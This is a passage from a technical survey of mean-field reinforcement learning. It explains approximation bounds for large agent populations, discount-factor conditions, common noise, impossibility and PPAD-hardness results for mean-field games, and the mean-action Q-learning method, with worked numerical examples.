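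This is the error from a single step. At the next step, the $N$ agents start from a slightly wrong distribution, and three things can go wrong as a result. Some agents are in different states than in the limit, which on its own passes the inherited error on at no more than its original size. The environment also responds to the different crowd, by at most $L_P$ times the error, where $L_P$ is the Lipschitz constant of the transition probabilities. If the policy depends on the crowd as well, it adds at most $L_Q$ times the error, where $L_Q$ is the policy's Lipschitz constant. Writing $e_t$ for the average error at time $t$, we get

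$$e_{t+1} \;\le\; L\,e_t + \sqrt{\frac{|S|}{N}}, \qquad L = 1 + L_P + L_Q.$$

Both systems start from the same distribution, so $e_0 = 0$ and

$$e_t \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{|S|}{N}}\,\big(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{t-1}\big).$$

If $L = 2$, the bracket equals $2^t - 1$. For 25 states and 10,000 agents, the bound reaches 1.55 after five steps and exceeds 2, the largest possible difference, after six. With a million agents, the bound remains informative for eight steps, so a hundredfold increase in the population adds three steps.

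Discounting can rescue the total. Let $V_N(\pi)$ be the average discounted reward per agent when $N$ agents follow policy $\pi$, let $V_\infty(\pi)$ be the same quantity in the limit, and let $L_{\bar r}$ be the Lipschitz constant of the population's average reward. Multiplying the error at time $t$ by $\gamma^t L_{\bar r}$ and summing over time gives

$$|V_N(\pi) - V_\infty(\pi)| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\,L_{\bar r}}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma L)}\,\sqrt{\frac{|S|}{N}}, \qquad \text{provided that } \gamma L < 1.$$

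If $\gamma L$ is 1 or more, the errors grow at least as fast as discounting shrinks them, and the sum diverges.

The bound holds for every policy with the stated Lipschitz constant, including the best policy for $N$ agents and the best policy for the limit. The limiting policy may perform better in the limit than with $N$ agents, and the best $N$-agent policy may perform worse, but each difference is at most the right-hand side of the bound. With $N$ agents, the limiting policy therefore falls short of the best $N$-agent policy by at most twice the right-hand side.

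Individual agents also become simpler to describe. Each agent influences the others only through a share of size $1/N$, so agents that start out independent remain nearly independent. Physicists call this effect propagation of chaos, with "chaos" meaning independence. Carmona and Laurière give a version that assumes only continuity, without Lipschitz constants. They drive the $N$-agent system and the limiting system with the same random shocks and show that, for any fixed policy, agent and time, the agent's state converges to its limiting counterpart. Because the assumption is weaker, the result gives no convergence rate, so a designer cannot use it to judge whether 100 agents are enough.

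The factor $\sqrt{|S|}$ comes from tracking the whole distribution. If the rewards and dynamics depend only on one share, such as the fraction of robots that are charging, the one-step error in that share is at most $1/(2\sqrt N)$, regardless of the number of states. For 10,000 agents, this bound is 0.005, compared with 0.05 for the full distribution over 25 states.

### The cooperative theorems and the cap on the discount factor

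Gu, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Mean-Field Controls with Q-learning for Cooperative MARL*, proved a result of this kind for cooperative agents with finitely many states and actions. For a large enough $N$, any policy whose average reward per agent is within $\epsilon_2$ of the optimum in the limiting problem is within $\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2$ of the optimum for the $N$ agents, where the approximation error $\epsilon_1$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. The theorem requires $\gamma\,(1+2L_P)(1+L_Q) < 1$. This is stricter than the condition derived above because rewards and transitions may also depend on the other agents' actions, whose distribution shifts whenever the distribution of states does.

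Mondal and colleagues extended the result to agents that also share a global state, such as a market price or the weather. They prove two bounds:

| What rewards and transitions may depend on | Order of the error | Condition on $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Others' states and actions | $(\sqrt{\lvert S\rvert}+\sqrt{\lvert A\rvert})/\sqrt N$ | $\gamma\,(1+2L_P+L_Q(1+L_P)) < 1$ |
| Others' states only | $\sqrt{\lvert S\rvert}/\sqrt N$ | $\gamma\,(1+L_P+L_Q) < 1$ |

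Neither error depends on the number of global states. In both cases, an agent's action may still affect its own reward and next state.

The conditions are demanding. If $L_P + L_Q = 1$, the weaker one becomes $2\gamma < 1$, so $\gamma$ must be below 0.5. A reward ten steps away then counts for less than a thousandth of an immediate one. With $L_P = L_Q = 0.5$, the stricter condition requires $\gamma$ to be below about 0.36. For a discount factor of 0.99, which is common in reinforcement learning, even the weaker condition requires $L_P + L_Q$ to be below about 0.0101. The agents would then hardly interact, since moving the entire population from one state to another could change an agent's transition and action probabilities by only about 0.02 in total.

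The table shows how large the bound is, when it applies, for 25 states, rewards between 0 and 1, $L = 2$ and $L_{\bar r} = 1$. It gives the bound on $|V_N(\pi) - V_\infty(\pi)|$ as a percentage of the largest possible discounted reward, $1/(1-\gamma)$.

| Agents | One-step sampling error, at most | Value error, $\gamma = 0.4$ | Value error, $\gamma = 0.49$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 100% | over 100% |
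| 2,500 | 0.1 | 20% | over 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 10% | over 100% |
| 250,000 | 0.01 | 2% | 25% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 1% | 12% |

An entry of 100 percent or more is useless, since no two policies could differ by more than that. The entries in each column fall tenfold when the population grows a hundredfold. But raising $\gamma$ from 0.4 to 0.49 increases the number of agents needed for a 10 percent guarantee from 10,000 to 1.5 million.

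Both papers compare the limiting policy only with other policies that all agents share. Their theorems therefore do not cover what a team loses by giving up named assignments in the task-splitting games, such as the loss of 0.08 for 100 agents with the graded reward. In the version that rewards only an exact even split, the theorems give no useful bound. Moving one agent changes the distribution by $2/N$ and the reward by 1, so the Lipschitz constant is at least $N/2$, which grows faster than the sampling error shrinks.

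### Discount factors above the cap

Motte and Pham (2022), in *Quantitative propagation of chaos for mean field Markov decision process*, prove a bound on the approximation error that holds for every discount factor below 1. They compare the limit with the best of all $N$-agent policies, including those in which every agent follows a different rule and reacts to the random shocks of all the others. The bound therefore includes any loss from no longer assigning specific rules to specific agents.

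The cap disappears because the rewards are bounded, so the error estimate never needs to exceed the largest possible difference. *Mean-field Markov decision processes with common noise and open-loop controls* (2019), an earlier paper by Motte and Pham, splits time at a cut-off. The regularity of the dynamics keeps the two systems close before the cut-off, and discounting makes the effect of any difference small after it.

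A rough calculation shows what this costs. Let $\delta$ be the one-step sampling error and $\tau$ the cut-off. If $\gamma L > 1$, the errors before the cut-off add up to about $(\gamma L)^\tau \delta$, and the rewards after it are worth about $\gamma^\tau$. The two balance when $L^\tau \delta = 1$, which gives a total error of order

$$\delta^{\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{|\ln \gamma|}{\ln L}.$$

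Motte and Pham's exponent has this form, with twice the Lipschitz constant of their transition function in place of $L$, and with $\kappa = 1$ whenever the formula gives more than 1. The full $1/\sqrt N$ rate therefore holds in the regime where Gu and colleagues and Mondal and colleagues prove their results. Outside that regime, the guarantee still holds, but the error bound shrinks very slowly. With $L = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, $\kappa$ is about 0.15, and the bound shrinks like $N^{-0.076}$. Halving it requires roughly 9,000 times as many agents, compared with four times as many when $\kappa = 1$.

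Motte and Pham cannot follow the two systems side by side, because a team with $N$ different rules has no obvious counterpart in the limit. They compare the Bellman updates instead. Each update shrinks errors by the factor $\gamma$, so if one round of the $N$-agent update and one round of the limiting update give nearly the same result, the value functions that solve the two Bellman equations must also be close. The argument also gives a way to turn a nearly optimal policy for the limit into a nearly optimal one for $N$ agents.

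Mondal and colleagues distinguish this theorem from their own because it concerns open-loop policies, which they describe as essentially sequences of actions rather than maps from states to actions. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because Motte and Pham's controls may respond to every past random shock. Those shocks and the earlier actions determine the current states, so any state-based policy can be written as such a control.

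Continuous states make the sampling error worse. If an agent's state and action together have $k$ continuous coordinates, with $k$ at least 3, Motte and Pham's sampling error shrinks like $N^{-1/k}$. With six coordinates, halving it takes 64 times as many agents, even before the exponent $\kappa$ is applied.

Large discount factors may not make the approximation bad, because an upper bound only limits how large the error can be. The true error may be tiny even when the bound is useless. The formula $L = 1 + L_P + L_Q$ is pessimistic in particular because it ignores forgetting. For example, if a dispatcher sends each robot to a random zone with probability 0.9 at each step, whatever the robot was doing, only the other tenth of the moves can carry an error forward. If $L_P + L_Q = 1$ for those moves, the true multiplier is at most 0.2 and the sum converges for every $\gamma$ below 1, whereas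 the general formula never gives a multiplier below 1.

Proving that a long horizon damages the approximation requires an example of a system in which it does, and impossibility proofs provide some. The upper bounds are also hard for designers to use, because they depend on constants that nobody can determine from a real fleet. Comparing transitions under two observed crowds gives only a lower bound on $L_P$, since transitions could change more sharply under a crowd that has not occurred yet.

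### Common noise

Random shocks that hit agents independently average out in a large population, but shocks that hit all agents at once, called common noise, do not. Carmona and Laurière give the example of a network of computers, each either defended or undefended and either infected or susceptible. A planner chooses the probability that computers in each of these four states switch their protection on or off, and the common noise is a shock to the intensity of attacks.

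Suppose that each computer catches an infection with probability 0.1 on a quiet day and 0.5 on an attack day, and that the two kinds of day are equally likely. Among 10,000 initially healthy computers, the infected share will be within about a percentage point of 10 percent on a quiet day and 50 percent on an attack day. Adding computers brings the share closer to these values, not to the overall average of 30 percent, so a limiting model that used 30 percent would be wrong by about 20 percentage points every day, however large $N$ is.

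The correct limit keeps the common shock $\varepsilon^0$ as an input and averages out only the individual ones. The next distribution is $\Phi(\mu, h, \varepsilon^0)$, and the Bellman equation gains an expectation:

$$V(\mu) = \max_h \Big[\, \bar r(\mu,h) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(\Phi(\mu,h,\varepsilon^0))\big] \,\Big].$$

The limiting problem is still a Markov decision process with distributions as its states, but these distributions now evolve randomly, so the planner can no longer compute the population's path in advance. A good policy has to respond to the current distribution, so somebody must measure it, or at least observe the common shocks and work out their effects. In the limit, the agents are now independent only given the common shocks, much as two computers' infections are unrelated once we know what kind of day it was. Carmona and Laurière point out that a planner creates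 the same kind of randomness when exploring by drawing one random rule and sending it to every agent.

The simple error calculation fails under common noise. Mondal and colleagues explain that when we count the agents in a given local state under a given global state, every term contains the same random global state, so the terms are correlated and the law of large numbers no longer applies. They instead fix a possible path of the global state, along which the limiting population moves deterministically, and average over paths at the end. To compare the finite and limiting systems, they use a chain of hybrids in which $N$ real agents run for the first $k$ steps and the limiting dynamics take over afterwards. Neighbouring hybrids differ in only one step, in which the agents' local moves are independent given the past. This is why the number of global states does not appear in the error.

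The experiment in the same paper is weaker evidence than the theorem. A company runs $N$ firms, each making a product with one of ten quality levels. Each firm decides whether to pay for an improvement, and the global state is a price that falls as the average quality in the previous period rises. Over 25 random seeds, the gap between a learned policy's value for $N$ firms and its value in the limit shrinks as $N$ grows. But the price is a fixed function of past quality, so it is not random in the limit, and the experiment does not test common noise. The price rule also violates the theorem's continuity assumption. Two almost identical average qualities lead with certainty to two different prices, and the distance between those outcomes is the largest possible in the paper's measure. The experiment suggests that the approximation can work outside the theorem's assumptions, at least in this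 model.

In some applications, a controller must send every agent the same instruction. *Limit theory for mean-field control problems with common noise adapted controls* (2025) studies this case in continuous time. With $N$ agents, the controller may use all of their individual shocks, whereas in the limit it sees only the common noise. The paper aims to prove that the $N$-agent problem converges to the limit problem and to establish the rate. Convergence would mean that, in a large population, a controller that cannot treat agents differently gains little from knowing their individual shocks.

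### Approximate equilibria in games

For self-interested agents, the corresponding theorem bounds exploitability. Guo and Laurière (2026), in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, prove a simple version over a finite horizon. If all $N$ agents follow a policy that is an equilibrium of the mean-field game, then for any $\epsilon > 0$ there is a population size beyond which no agent can gain more than $\epsilon$ by switching to another policy that depends on its own state and the time. The theorem assumes that rewards are continuous in the population distribution and that transitions do not depend on the population. For instance, it allows drivers to dislike a crowded road but not to be slowed down by the crowd.

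The theorem gives no rate, but one follows if the rewards have a Lipschitz constant $L_R$ with respect to the distribution over the $d$ state-action pairs. Since the crowd does not affect transitions, the other $N-1$ agents move independently of each other and of the deviator. Their distribution misses the limiting one by at most about $\sqrt{d/N}$ on average, and the deviator itself shifts the distribution by at most $2/N$. In the limit, deviating gains nothing. Over $H$ periods the exploitability is therefore at most

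$$2\,H\,L_R\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}} + \frac{2}{N}\right).$$

No factor grows exponentially with time, because an error in the crowd's distribution at one step does not change how anyone moves at the next.

Even this bound can be loose, as in a small congestion game that is a special case of one Guo and Laurière describe. Drivers simultaneously choose between two roads. Each loses the share of drivers on the chosen road, and the first road carries a bonus of 0.2. In the mean-field equilibrium, drivers take the first road with probability 0.6, and both roads give an expected reward of −0.4. With $N$ drivers, a driver also adds to the congestion on the road it picks, and this raises the expected share less on the busier road. Always taking the first road is therefore better than mixing by exactly $0.08/N$. For ten drivers the gain is 0.008, whereas the bound above gives about 0.65. The random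 fluctuations of order $1/\sqrt N$ cancel here because the reward is linear in the shares.

The theorem shows that an equilibrium of the limit game is an approximate equilibrium for $N$ agents, but it does not imply that every equilibrium of the $N$-agent game resembles one in the limit. Guo and Laurière cite counterexamples by Doncel and colleagues from 2019. Agents who observe each other can, for example, sustain cooperation by threatening to punish anyone who deviates. In the limit, a single deviation does not change the population distribution, so the other agents would not know when to punish.

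## Impossibility proofs: when large is not large enough

Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, construct a mean-field game in which the approximation error itself grows exponentially with time, so the exponential growth of the error bounds is not always the result of a crude proof. They also prove that the limiting game can be intractable to solve, even when its dynamics are known exactly. Their only general assumption is that rewards and transition probabilities have finite Lipschitz constants.

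### Upper bounds for two kinds of game

In a finite-horizon game, play lasts $H$ steps and the policy may change from step to step. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no agent can earn more than $H$. Let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of the population update, meaning that one step under a fixed policy multiplies the gap between two distributions by at most $L$. If all $N$ agents follow the equilibrium of the limiting game, Yardim and colleagues bound the exploitability by a constant times

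$$\frac{H^2\,(L^H-1)}{(L-1)\sqrt N} \quad\text{if } L \neq 1, \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{H^3}{\sqrt N} \quad\text{if } L = 1.$$

The proof starts from the sampling error of order $1/\sqrt N$ per step. When $L = 1$, the bound grows as $H^3$ because errors add up in three places. The crowd's distribution accumulates an error at every step, a deviating agent's own state probabilities accumulate errors from every earlier crowd distribution, and the resulting errors in reward add up over all $H$ steps. Without the constant, the bound for a game with ten steps and a million agents is 1 when $L = 1$ and about 100 when $L = 2$. The second bound is useless because no agent can gain more than 10.

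In a stationary game, play never ends and later rewards are discounted. A solution is a policy and a distribution such that the distribution stays the same when everyone follows the policy, and the policy is a best response to the distribution. Here the bound is of order $(1-\gamma)^{-3}/\sqrt N$, provided that the population update never increases the distance between two distributions. At $\gamma = 0.99$, $(1-\gamma)^{-3}$ is a million, while the largest possible total discounted reward is 100. Ignoring the constant factor, it takes 100 million agents to reduce the bound to 100.

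### Six states and two actions

The counterexample for finite horizons is a game in which agents stand on the left or on the right and repeatedly bet on which side is more crowded. Each round takes two steps:

1. An agent on either side picks action A or B. It moves to one of four states that record its side and its choice.
2. It collects a reward and moves back to the left or the right. The probabilities depend only on how many agents were on each side, so neither its own side nor its choice matters.

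If a share $x$ of the agents is on the left, each agent goes left next with probability $\tfrac12 + 8(x - \tfrac12)$, cut off at 0 and 1. A share of 51 percent therefore becomes about 58 percent. Once more than 56.25 percent are on one side, everyone goes there and stays.

The reward for action A is the size of the agent's own side divided by the size of the larger side, and the reward for action B is the size of the other side divided by the same number. At an even split both rewards are 1, and when everyone is on one side, A gives 1 and B gives 0. A small bonus for the less common choice breaks the tie at an even split, and another bonus determines the action in the second step, which is otherwise irrelevant. As a result, the limiting game has a unique equilibrium, in which agents choose A or B with equal probability.

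In an infinite population, exactly half of the agents start on each side. The rule maps one half to one half, so the split stays equal whatever anyone does. With $N$ agents, each starts on a random side, and the share on the left typically differs from one half by about $1/(2\sqrt N)$. Every round multiplies this imbalance by eight. The table starts from a typical imbalance and leaves out the smaller random errors of later rounds.

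| Step | 10,000 agents | 1 million agents | 1 billion agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.5% | 50.05% | 50.0016% |
| 2 | 54% | 50.4% | 50.013% |
| 4 | 82% | 53.2% | 50.1% |
| 6 | 100% | 75.6% | 50.8% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 56.5% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The entries give the share of agents on the more crowded side. A population 100,000 times larger delays the collapse by only four steps.

A rigorous proof must rule out the possibility that later randomness keeps cancelling the imbalance. The appendix to *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* first shows that the initial share differs from one half by at least $1/(2\sqrt N)$ with probability at least 1/10. It then shows that, with probability at least 0.09 overall, the imbalance grows at least fivefold in every round until it can grow no further. Using fivefold rather than eightfold growth leaves room for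 new random errors. The expected number of rounds before all agents are on one side is at most $23 + \tfrac59 \log_5 N$.

From then on, agents who flip a coin earn 1/2 per round on average, while an agent who always picks A earns 1. A round takes two steps, so the deviator gains about $H/4$ over a long game. Fivefold growth per round is more than a doubling per step, so by the theorem, the limiting equilibrium has exploitability proportional to $H$ unless $N$ is at least of order $2^H$, which is 1,048,576 for $H = 20$ and about 1.07 billion for $H = 30$.

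These numbers show how fast the requirement grows and are not thresholds. The explicit bound in the proof subtracts more than 24 from $H/4$, so it guarantees nothing at either horizon. In the actual game, however, populations of this size are far too small. By the table's calculation, a million agents gather on one side after eight steps, and over 20 steps a deviator gains about 3 out of a possible 10. With a billion agents and 30 steps, the gain is about 5 out of 15. Keeping the crowd close to an even split until the last round would take about $8^H$ agents, or $10^{18}$ for $H = 20$. This agrees with a stronger version of the theorem that Yardim and colleagues mention without proof, in which transitions with Lipschitz constant $L$ require almost $L^H$ agents.

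This is consistent with the approximation theorems, because for any fixed $H$ the exploitability still falls to zero as $N$ grows. The game with $N$ agents is not hard to play well either, since if everyone always picks A, the exploitability per step is at most of order $(\log N)/H$. The limiting game is a poor guide to long games because a balance that is precarious with $N$ agents is permanent in the limit.

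The collapse occurs only if transitions depend on the crowd. Much work on finite-horizon games assumes that they do not, in which case the exploitability bound grows only linearly with $H$, as derived earlier. But this assumption excludes, for example, infections that spread faster when more people are infected. A weaker condition would prevent the collapse in the six-state game, where the imbalance would shrink each round if the slope were below 1 instead of 8. In practice, we therefore need to know whether a real crowd amplifies small deviations from its equilibrium, which we cannot learn from a worst-case theorem.

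### Discounting does not restore the usual rate

Discounting makes a late collapse less costly, so the corresponding result for stationary games is milder. Yardim and colleagues modify the six-state game so that the stationary equilibrium is unique, and they prove growth by a factor of two per round. The imbalance starts at about $1/\sqrt N$ and reaches order one after $\log_2 \sqrt N$ rounds, which is $\log_2 N$ steps. Rewards at that time carry the weight

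$$\gamma^{\log_2 N} = N^{-\log_2(1/\gamma)}.$$

For $N$ agents and any discount factor $\gamma$ between $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$ and 1, the lower bound on exploitability is $\gamma^{\log_2 N}$, up to a constant factor. For a million agents, $\log_2 N$ is about 20, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ this expression is about $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$, whereas $1/\sqrt N$ is 0.001.

| Discount factor | Exponent $\log_2(1/\gamma)$ | Lower-bound rate at 1 million agents | Increase in $N$ that halves it |
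|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.415 | 0.003 | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 0.152 | 0.12 | 96 times |
| 0.99 | 0.0145 | 0.82 | about 6 × 10²⁰ times |

Because the constant is unknown, the third column indicates the rate but does not predict any agent's gain. The proof lets the bonus for the less common choice shrink exponentially as $N$ grows, so strictly speaking it constructs a different game for each population size. The finite-horizon proof uses the same game for every $N$.

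Motte and Pham's exponent for cooperative control comes from the same kind of calculation, but their slow rate is an upper bound on the error. In games, the lower bound shows that the error can actually shrink at such a slow rate.

### Why the limiting game can be hard to solve

So far we have taken the limiting equilibrium as given, but it has to be computed, and how hard that is depends on the structure of the limiting game. Guo and Laurière present mean-field games as a tractable way to study approximate equilibria of otherwise difficult games. Yardim and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, solving the limiting game is PPAD-complete, which puts it in the same complexity class as finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game with general payoffs.

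PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists and the difficulty is finding it. The defining example is a map of one-way streets on which every junction has at most one street in and at most one street out. A traveller starts at a junction with a street out and none in. The route can never return to a junction it has visited, since that junction would need another street in, so it must reach a dead end. The task is to find a dead end or another starting point.

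Two short programs describe the map, so it need not be drawn in full. Given the name of a junction, one returns the next junction and the other returns the previous one. If names are 100 bits long, there can be $10^{30}$ junctions, and following the route may take about as many steps.

A problem belongs to PPAD if it can be efficiently translated into the street problem. It is PPAD-complete if the street problem can also be efficiently translated into it, so an efficient algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem would solve every problem in the class. Garrido-Merchán notes that the hardness of PPAD is widely believed but not proved. These mean-field problems therefore have no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = PPAD, which would mean that every problem in the class has one.

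The first hard problem is to find a stationary distribution when every agent follows a given policy, so no optimisation is involved. The distribution must stay the same from one step to the next, up to an error of $\epsilon/|S|$ in each state. This problem is PPAD-complete for some fixed $\epsilon$ when transitions depend on the population distribution. When they don't, it is a system of linear equations, which a computer can solve quickly.

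The proof constructs a population that acts as a circuit. A circuit with $V$ gates becomes a system with one base state and at most one further state per gate. The share of agents in a gate's state, multiplied by $8V$, represents the gate's output, which lies between 0 and 1. Agents move from the base state to a gate's state and return at the next step. The probability of moving to a gate's state is $f/\mu(\text{base})$, where $\mu(\text{base})$ is the share of agents in the base state and $f$ is the share that represents the correct output for the gate's inputs. For an addition gate, $f$ is a weighted sum of the shares in two other gates' states.

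When the population is at rest, the share in the gate's state equals the inflow,

$$\mu(\text{base}) \cdot \frac{f}{\mu(\text{base})} = f,$$

so every gate has the right output for its inputs. Gates may feed back into each other in loops, and finding outputs that are all consistent with each other is a known PPAD-complete problem. The system has at most $V + 1$ states, so the difficulty grows with $|S|$. The number of agents does not appear, since the population is already infinite.

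Many learning algorithms avoid this problem by assuming that the population update is a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the distance between any two distributions by a factor below 1, whatever the policy. Each policy then has exactly one stationary distribution, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting point. A contraction also stops sampling errors from building up, which makes the mean-field limit a better approximation. However, the assumption restricts these algorithms to systems in which the population has a weak influence or an agent's state soon stops depending on its past states.

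The second problem is to find an equilibrium of a two-step game ($H = 2$), in which agents choose an action, move to a new state and receive a reward that depends on where the others went. Finding an equilibrium with exploitability of at most $\epsilon/|S|$ is PPAD-complete for a fixed $\epsilon$, even though the transitions do not depend on the population. Population-independent dynamics therefore make the limiting game a good approximation, but they do not make it easy to solve.

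With linear rewards, the difficulty comes from two-player games, any of which can be encoded as a mean-field game. Half of the population starts in a state that represents the first player and half in a state that represents the second. Each agent's action takes it to a state that represents one of its player's strategies, and its reward is that strategy's average payoff against the other half of the population. An equilibrium of this mean-field game gives an equilibrium of the two-player game, with population shares in place of probabilities. The required accuracy $\epsilon$ is part of the input in the linear-reward version, so the theorem does not rule out an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in $1/\epsilon$.

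### Monotone rewards and regularisation

One condition that makes such games solvable is monotonicity, which requires that rewards fall, on balance, where the crowd grows. If rewards depend on the state and the crowd, the condition is

$$\sum_s \big(\mu(s) - \mu'(s)\big)\,\big(r(s,\mu) - r(s,\mu')\big) \le 0 \quad\text{for all } \mu, \mu'.$$

The condition holds under congestion but fails when agents want to be where everyone else is. The embedded two-player game meets it when the two players' payoffs always add up to the same constant, because the left-hand side is then zero. These are also the two-player games that linear programming solves efficiently, so the condition is a sensible boundary between tractable and hard games.

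With monotone rewards and population-independent dynamics, fictitious play and mirror descent converge to an equilibrium, at least in idealised continuous time. In fictitious play, agents respond to the average of all past crowds, not just the latest one. The two-road game from the approximation theorems shows why the averaging matters. In equilibrium, 60 percent of drivers take the first road because of its bonus of 0.2. If drivers respond only to the previous day's traffic, they all take the first road after a day when fewer than 60 percent used it, all avoid it the next day, and keep switching forever.

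Regularisation changes the rewards instead. The usual version adds a bonus for randomness, equal to a weight $\tau$ times the entropy of the agent's choice. The best response then shifts smoothly with the traffic. If a share $p$ used the first road yesterday, the share today is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(1.2 - 2p)/\tau}}.$$

This map is a contraction when $\tau$ exceeds 0.5, so daily responses converge from any starting point, but to the equilibrium of the modified game. The last column shows how much a driver could gain in the original game by always taking the first road.

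| Weight $\tau$ | Daily responses | Equilibrium share on the first road | Gain from deviating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | swing forever | 60% | 0 |
| 0.1 | swing forever | 58.3% | 0.014 |
| 0.6 | converge | 54.5% | 0.050 |
| 1 | converge | 53.3% | 0.062 |

A small regularisation weight gives a small bias but does not stop the swings. Adding drivers would not remove the bias, since it is already present in the infinite game. Yardim and colleagues note that guarantees for learning stationary equilibria typically require regularisation strong enough to leave this kind of bias. They knew of no reinforcement learning algorithm for these games that had a guarantee without such regularisation.

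The obstacle is computation rather than a shortage of data. *Model-Based RL for Mean-Field Games* (Huang, He and Krause, 2024) shows, without assuming contraction or monotonicity, that a modest number of samples contains enough information to identify an approximate equilibrium. Computing the equilibrium from those samples may still take exponential time.

### Lower bounds for cooperative control

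All these hardness and exploitability results concern equilibria. In mean-field control, a planner sets everyone's policy and nobody deviates, so the theorems do not apply. The six-state system is still informative for a planner who wants to maximise the average reward.

In the limit, the bonus for the less common action again makes a fair coin the planner's best choice at an even split. A planner who fixes this rule in advance for $N$ agents loses about half of the reward once the crowd has gathered on one side. The cut-off calculation, now with eightfold growth per round, gives a gap of order $N^{-|\ln\gamma|/\ln 8}$ between the rule's value for $N$ agents and its value in the limit whenever $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.35. The theorems of Gu and colleagues and Mondal and colleagues therefore need some cap on $\gamma$, because without one the $1/\sqrt N$ rate fails for certain fixed policies.

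A planner who observes the actual crowd avoids most of this loss, because the limiting Bellman equation also has a solution for one-sided crowds, which is to take action A. The loss comes from computing the population's path in advance and never checking it against the actual crowd.

Sharp results exist for the best achievable value when the planner may respond to everything. In continuous time with finitely many states and a finite horizon, Cecchin (2020) proves in *Finite state N-agent and mean field control problems* that the optimal value for $N$ agents approaches the limiting value at a rate of $1/\sqrt N$, without assuming convexity. The optimal rate improves to $1/N$ when costs are convex and sufficiently smooth, according to *Approximately optimal distributed controls for high-dimensional stochastic systems* (2025).

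The difference depends on whether the limiting value function is smooth. Random fluctuations in the crowd are of order $1/\sqrt N$. If the value function is smooth, upward and downward fluctuations cancel to first order and leave an error of order $1/N$. They do not cancel at a kink, which typically occurs where two very different plans are equally good. For smooth costs that need not be convex, *Sharp convergence rates for mean field control* (Cardaliaguet, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) proves the $1/N$ rate within a region where the value function is regular, while the rate over all starting distributions is slower in general.

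*The optimal rate of convergence in mean field control* (Munoz, 2026) shows that when $N$ agents move in a continuous space with $k \ge 3$ dimensions and costs are only Lipschitz continuous, the worst-case convergence rate is $N^{-1/k}$. This rate cannot be improved, because $N$ points cannot represent a spread-out distribution any more finely. In six dimensions, $N^{-1/k}$ is still 0.1 with a million agents.

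In one dimension the rate is $N^{-4/7}$, up to a logarithmic factor. This is better than the $N^{-1/2}$ rate of independent samples because cooperating agents can space themselves more evenly than random points. They have to work against their own random motion to keep this spacing, and the effort required prevents them from reaching the $1/N$ rate of perfectly placed points.

These lower bounds hold the horizon fixed and describe how the error depends on $N$. In Munoz's model, the crowd affects the agents' costs but not their movements, so no feedback can amplify an imbalance. None of these results is a cooperative counterpart of the $2^H$ theorem for a planner who can observe the crowd. The error bound of Mondal and colleagues contains a factor that grows exponentially with time, but it is only an upper bound.

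## Averaging the neighbours' actions: the 2018 method

Mean-field learning with neural networks began with *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2018). The method gives each agent its own Q-function, which takes the average of the neighbours' actions instead of the full list. The neighbours may be all the other agents or only the four adjacent ones. The method needs neither an infinite population nor a limit theorem. Because each agent has its own reward, the goal is a Nash equilibrium.

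The method simplifies Nash Q-learning, which Hu and Wellman designed for agents with partly conflicting interests (*Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, 2003). Each agent keeps a Q-value for every joint action. In each state, the agents' Q-values form the payoff table of a one-shot game, called the stage game. The algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium of this game and uses each agent's equilibrium payoff where ordinary Q-learning uses the maximum Q-value. With many agents, the table becomes too large and finding an equilibrium takes too much computation.

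### From joint actions to a mean action

Let agent $i$ have $n$ neighbours, and write each neighbour's action $a_k$ as a vector with a single 1. Yang and colleagues start by assuming that the Q-function is an average of pairwise terms:

$$Q_i(\mathbf{s}, \mathbf{a}) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k} q_i(\mathbf{s}, a_i, a_k).$$

With 100 neighbours and five actions per agent, the pairwise factorisation reduces the number of values an agent needs per state from $5^{101}$, one for each joint action, to 25, one for each pair of actions.

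The mean action is $\bar a_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k a_k$. Each neighbour's action differs from it by $\delta_k = a_k - \bar a_i$, and a Taylor expansion around $\bar a_i$ gives

$$Q_i(\mathbf{s}, \mathbf{a}) = q_i(\mathbf{s}, a_i, \bar a_i) + \nabla q_i \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_k \delta_k\Big) + \frac{1}{2n}\sum_k R_k.$$

The differences from an average sum to zero, so the middle term vanishes. Each remainder $R_k$ is a second-order term in $\delta_k$. If the gradient of $q_i$ has Lipschitz constant $M$, then $R_k$ lies between $-2M$ and $2M$. Yang and colleagues argue that the remainders fluctuate around zero and tend to cancel, which leaves $Q_i(\mathbf{s}, \mathbf{a}) \approx q_i(\mathbf{s}, a_i, \bar a_i)$.

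The remainders need not cancel. Suppose that each neighbour chooses up or down and that $q_i$ equals $x^2$, where $x$ is 1 for up, 0 for down, and the share choosing up for the mean action. If half choose up, the average of $q_i$ over the neighbours is 0.5, but its value at the mean action is $0.5^2 = 0.25$. Every remainder is 0.25, so the gap is the same for four neighbours as for four million.

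For discrete actions, however, this error is avoidable. The true pairwise values exist only for the $|A|$ actual actions, and nothing dictates how to fill in the values between them. The straight-line choice is

$$q_i(\mathbf{s}, a_i, x) = \sum_{b \in A} x_b\, q_i(\mathbf{s}, a_i, b),$$

where $x_b$ is the share of neighbours taking action $b$. With this choice, averaging the actions gives exactly the same result as averaging the pairwise values. In the example, $x$ replaces $x^2$ and the answer is 0.5. Once we grant the pairwise factorisation, averaging therefore costs nothing, and any real loss comes from the factorisation.

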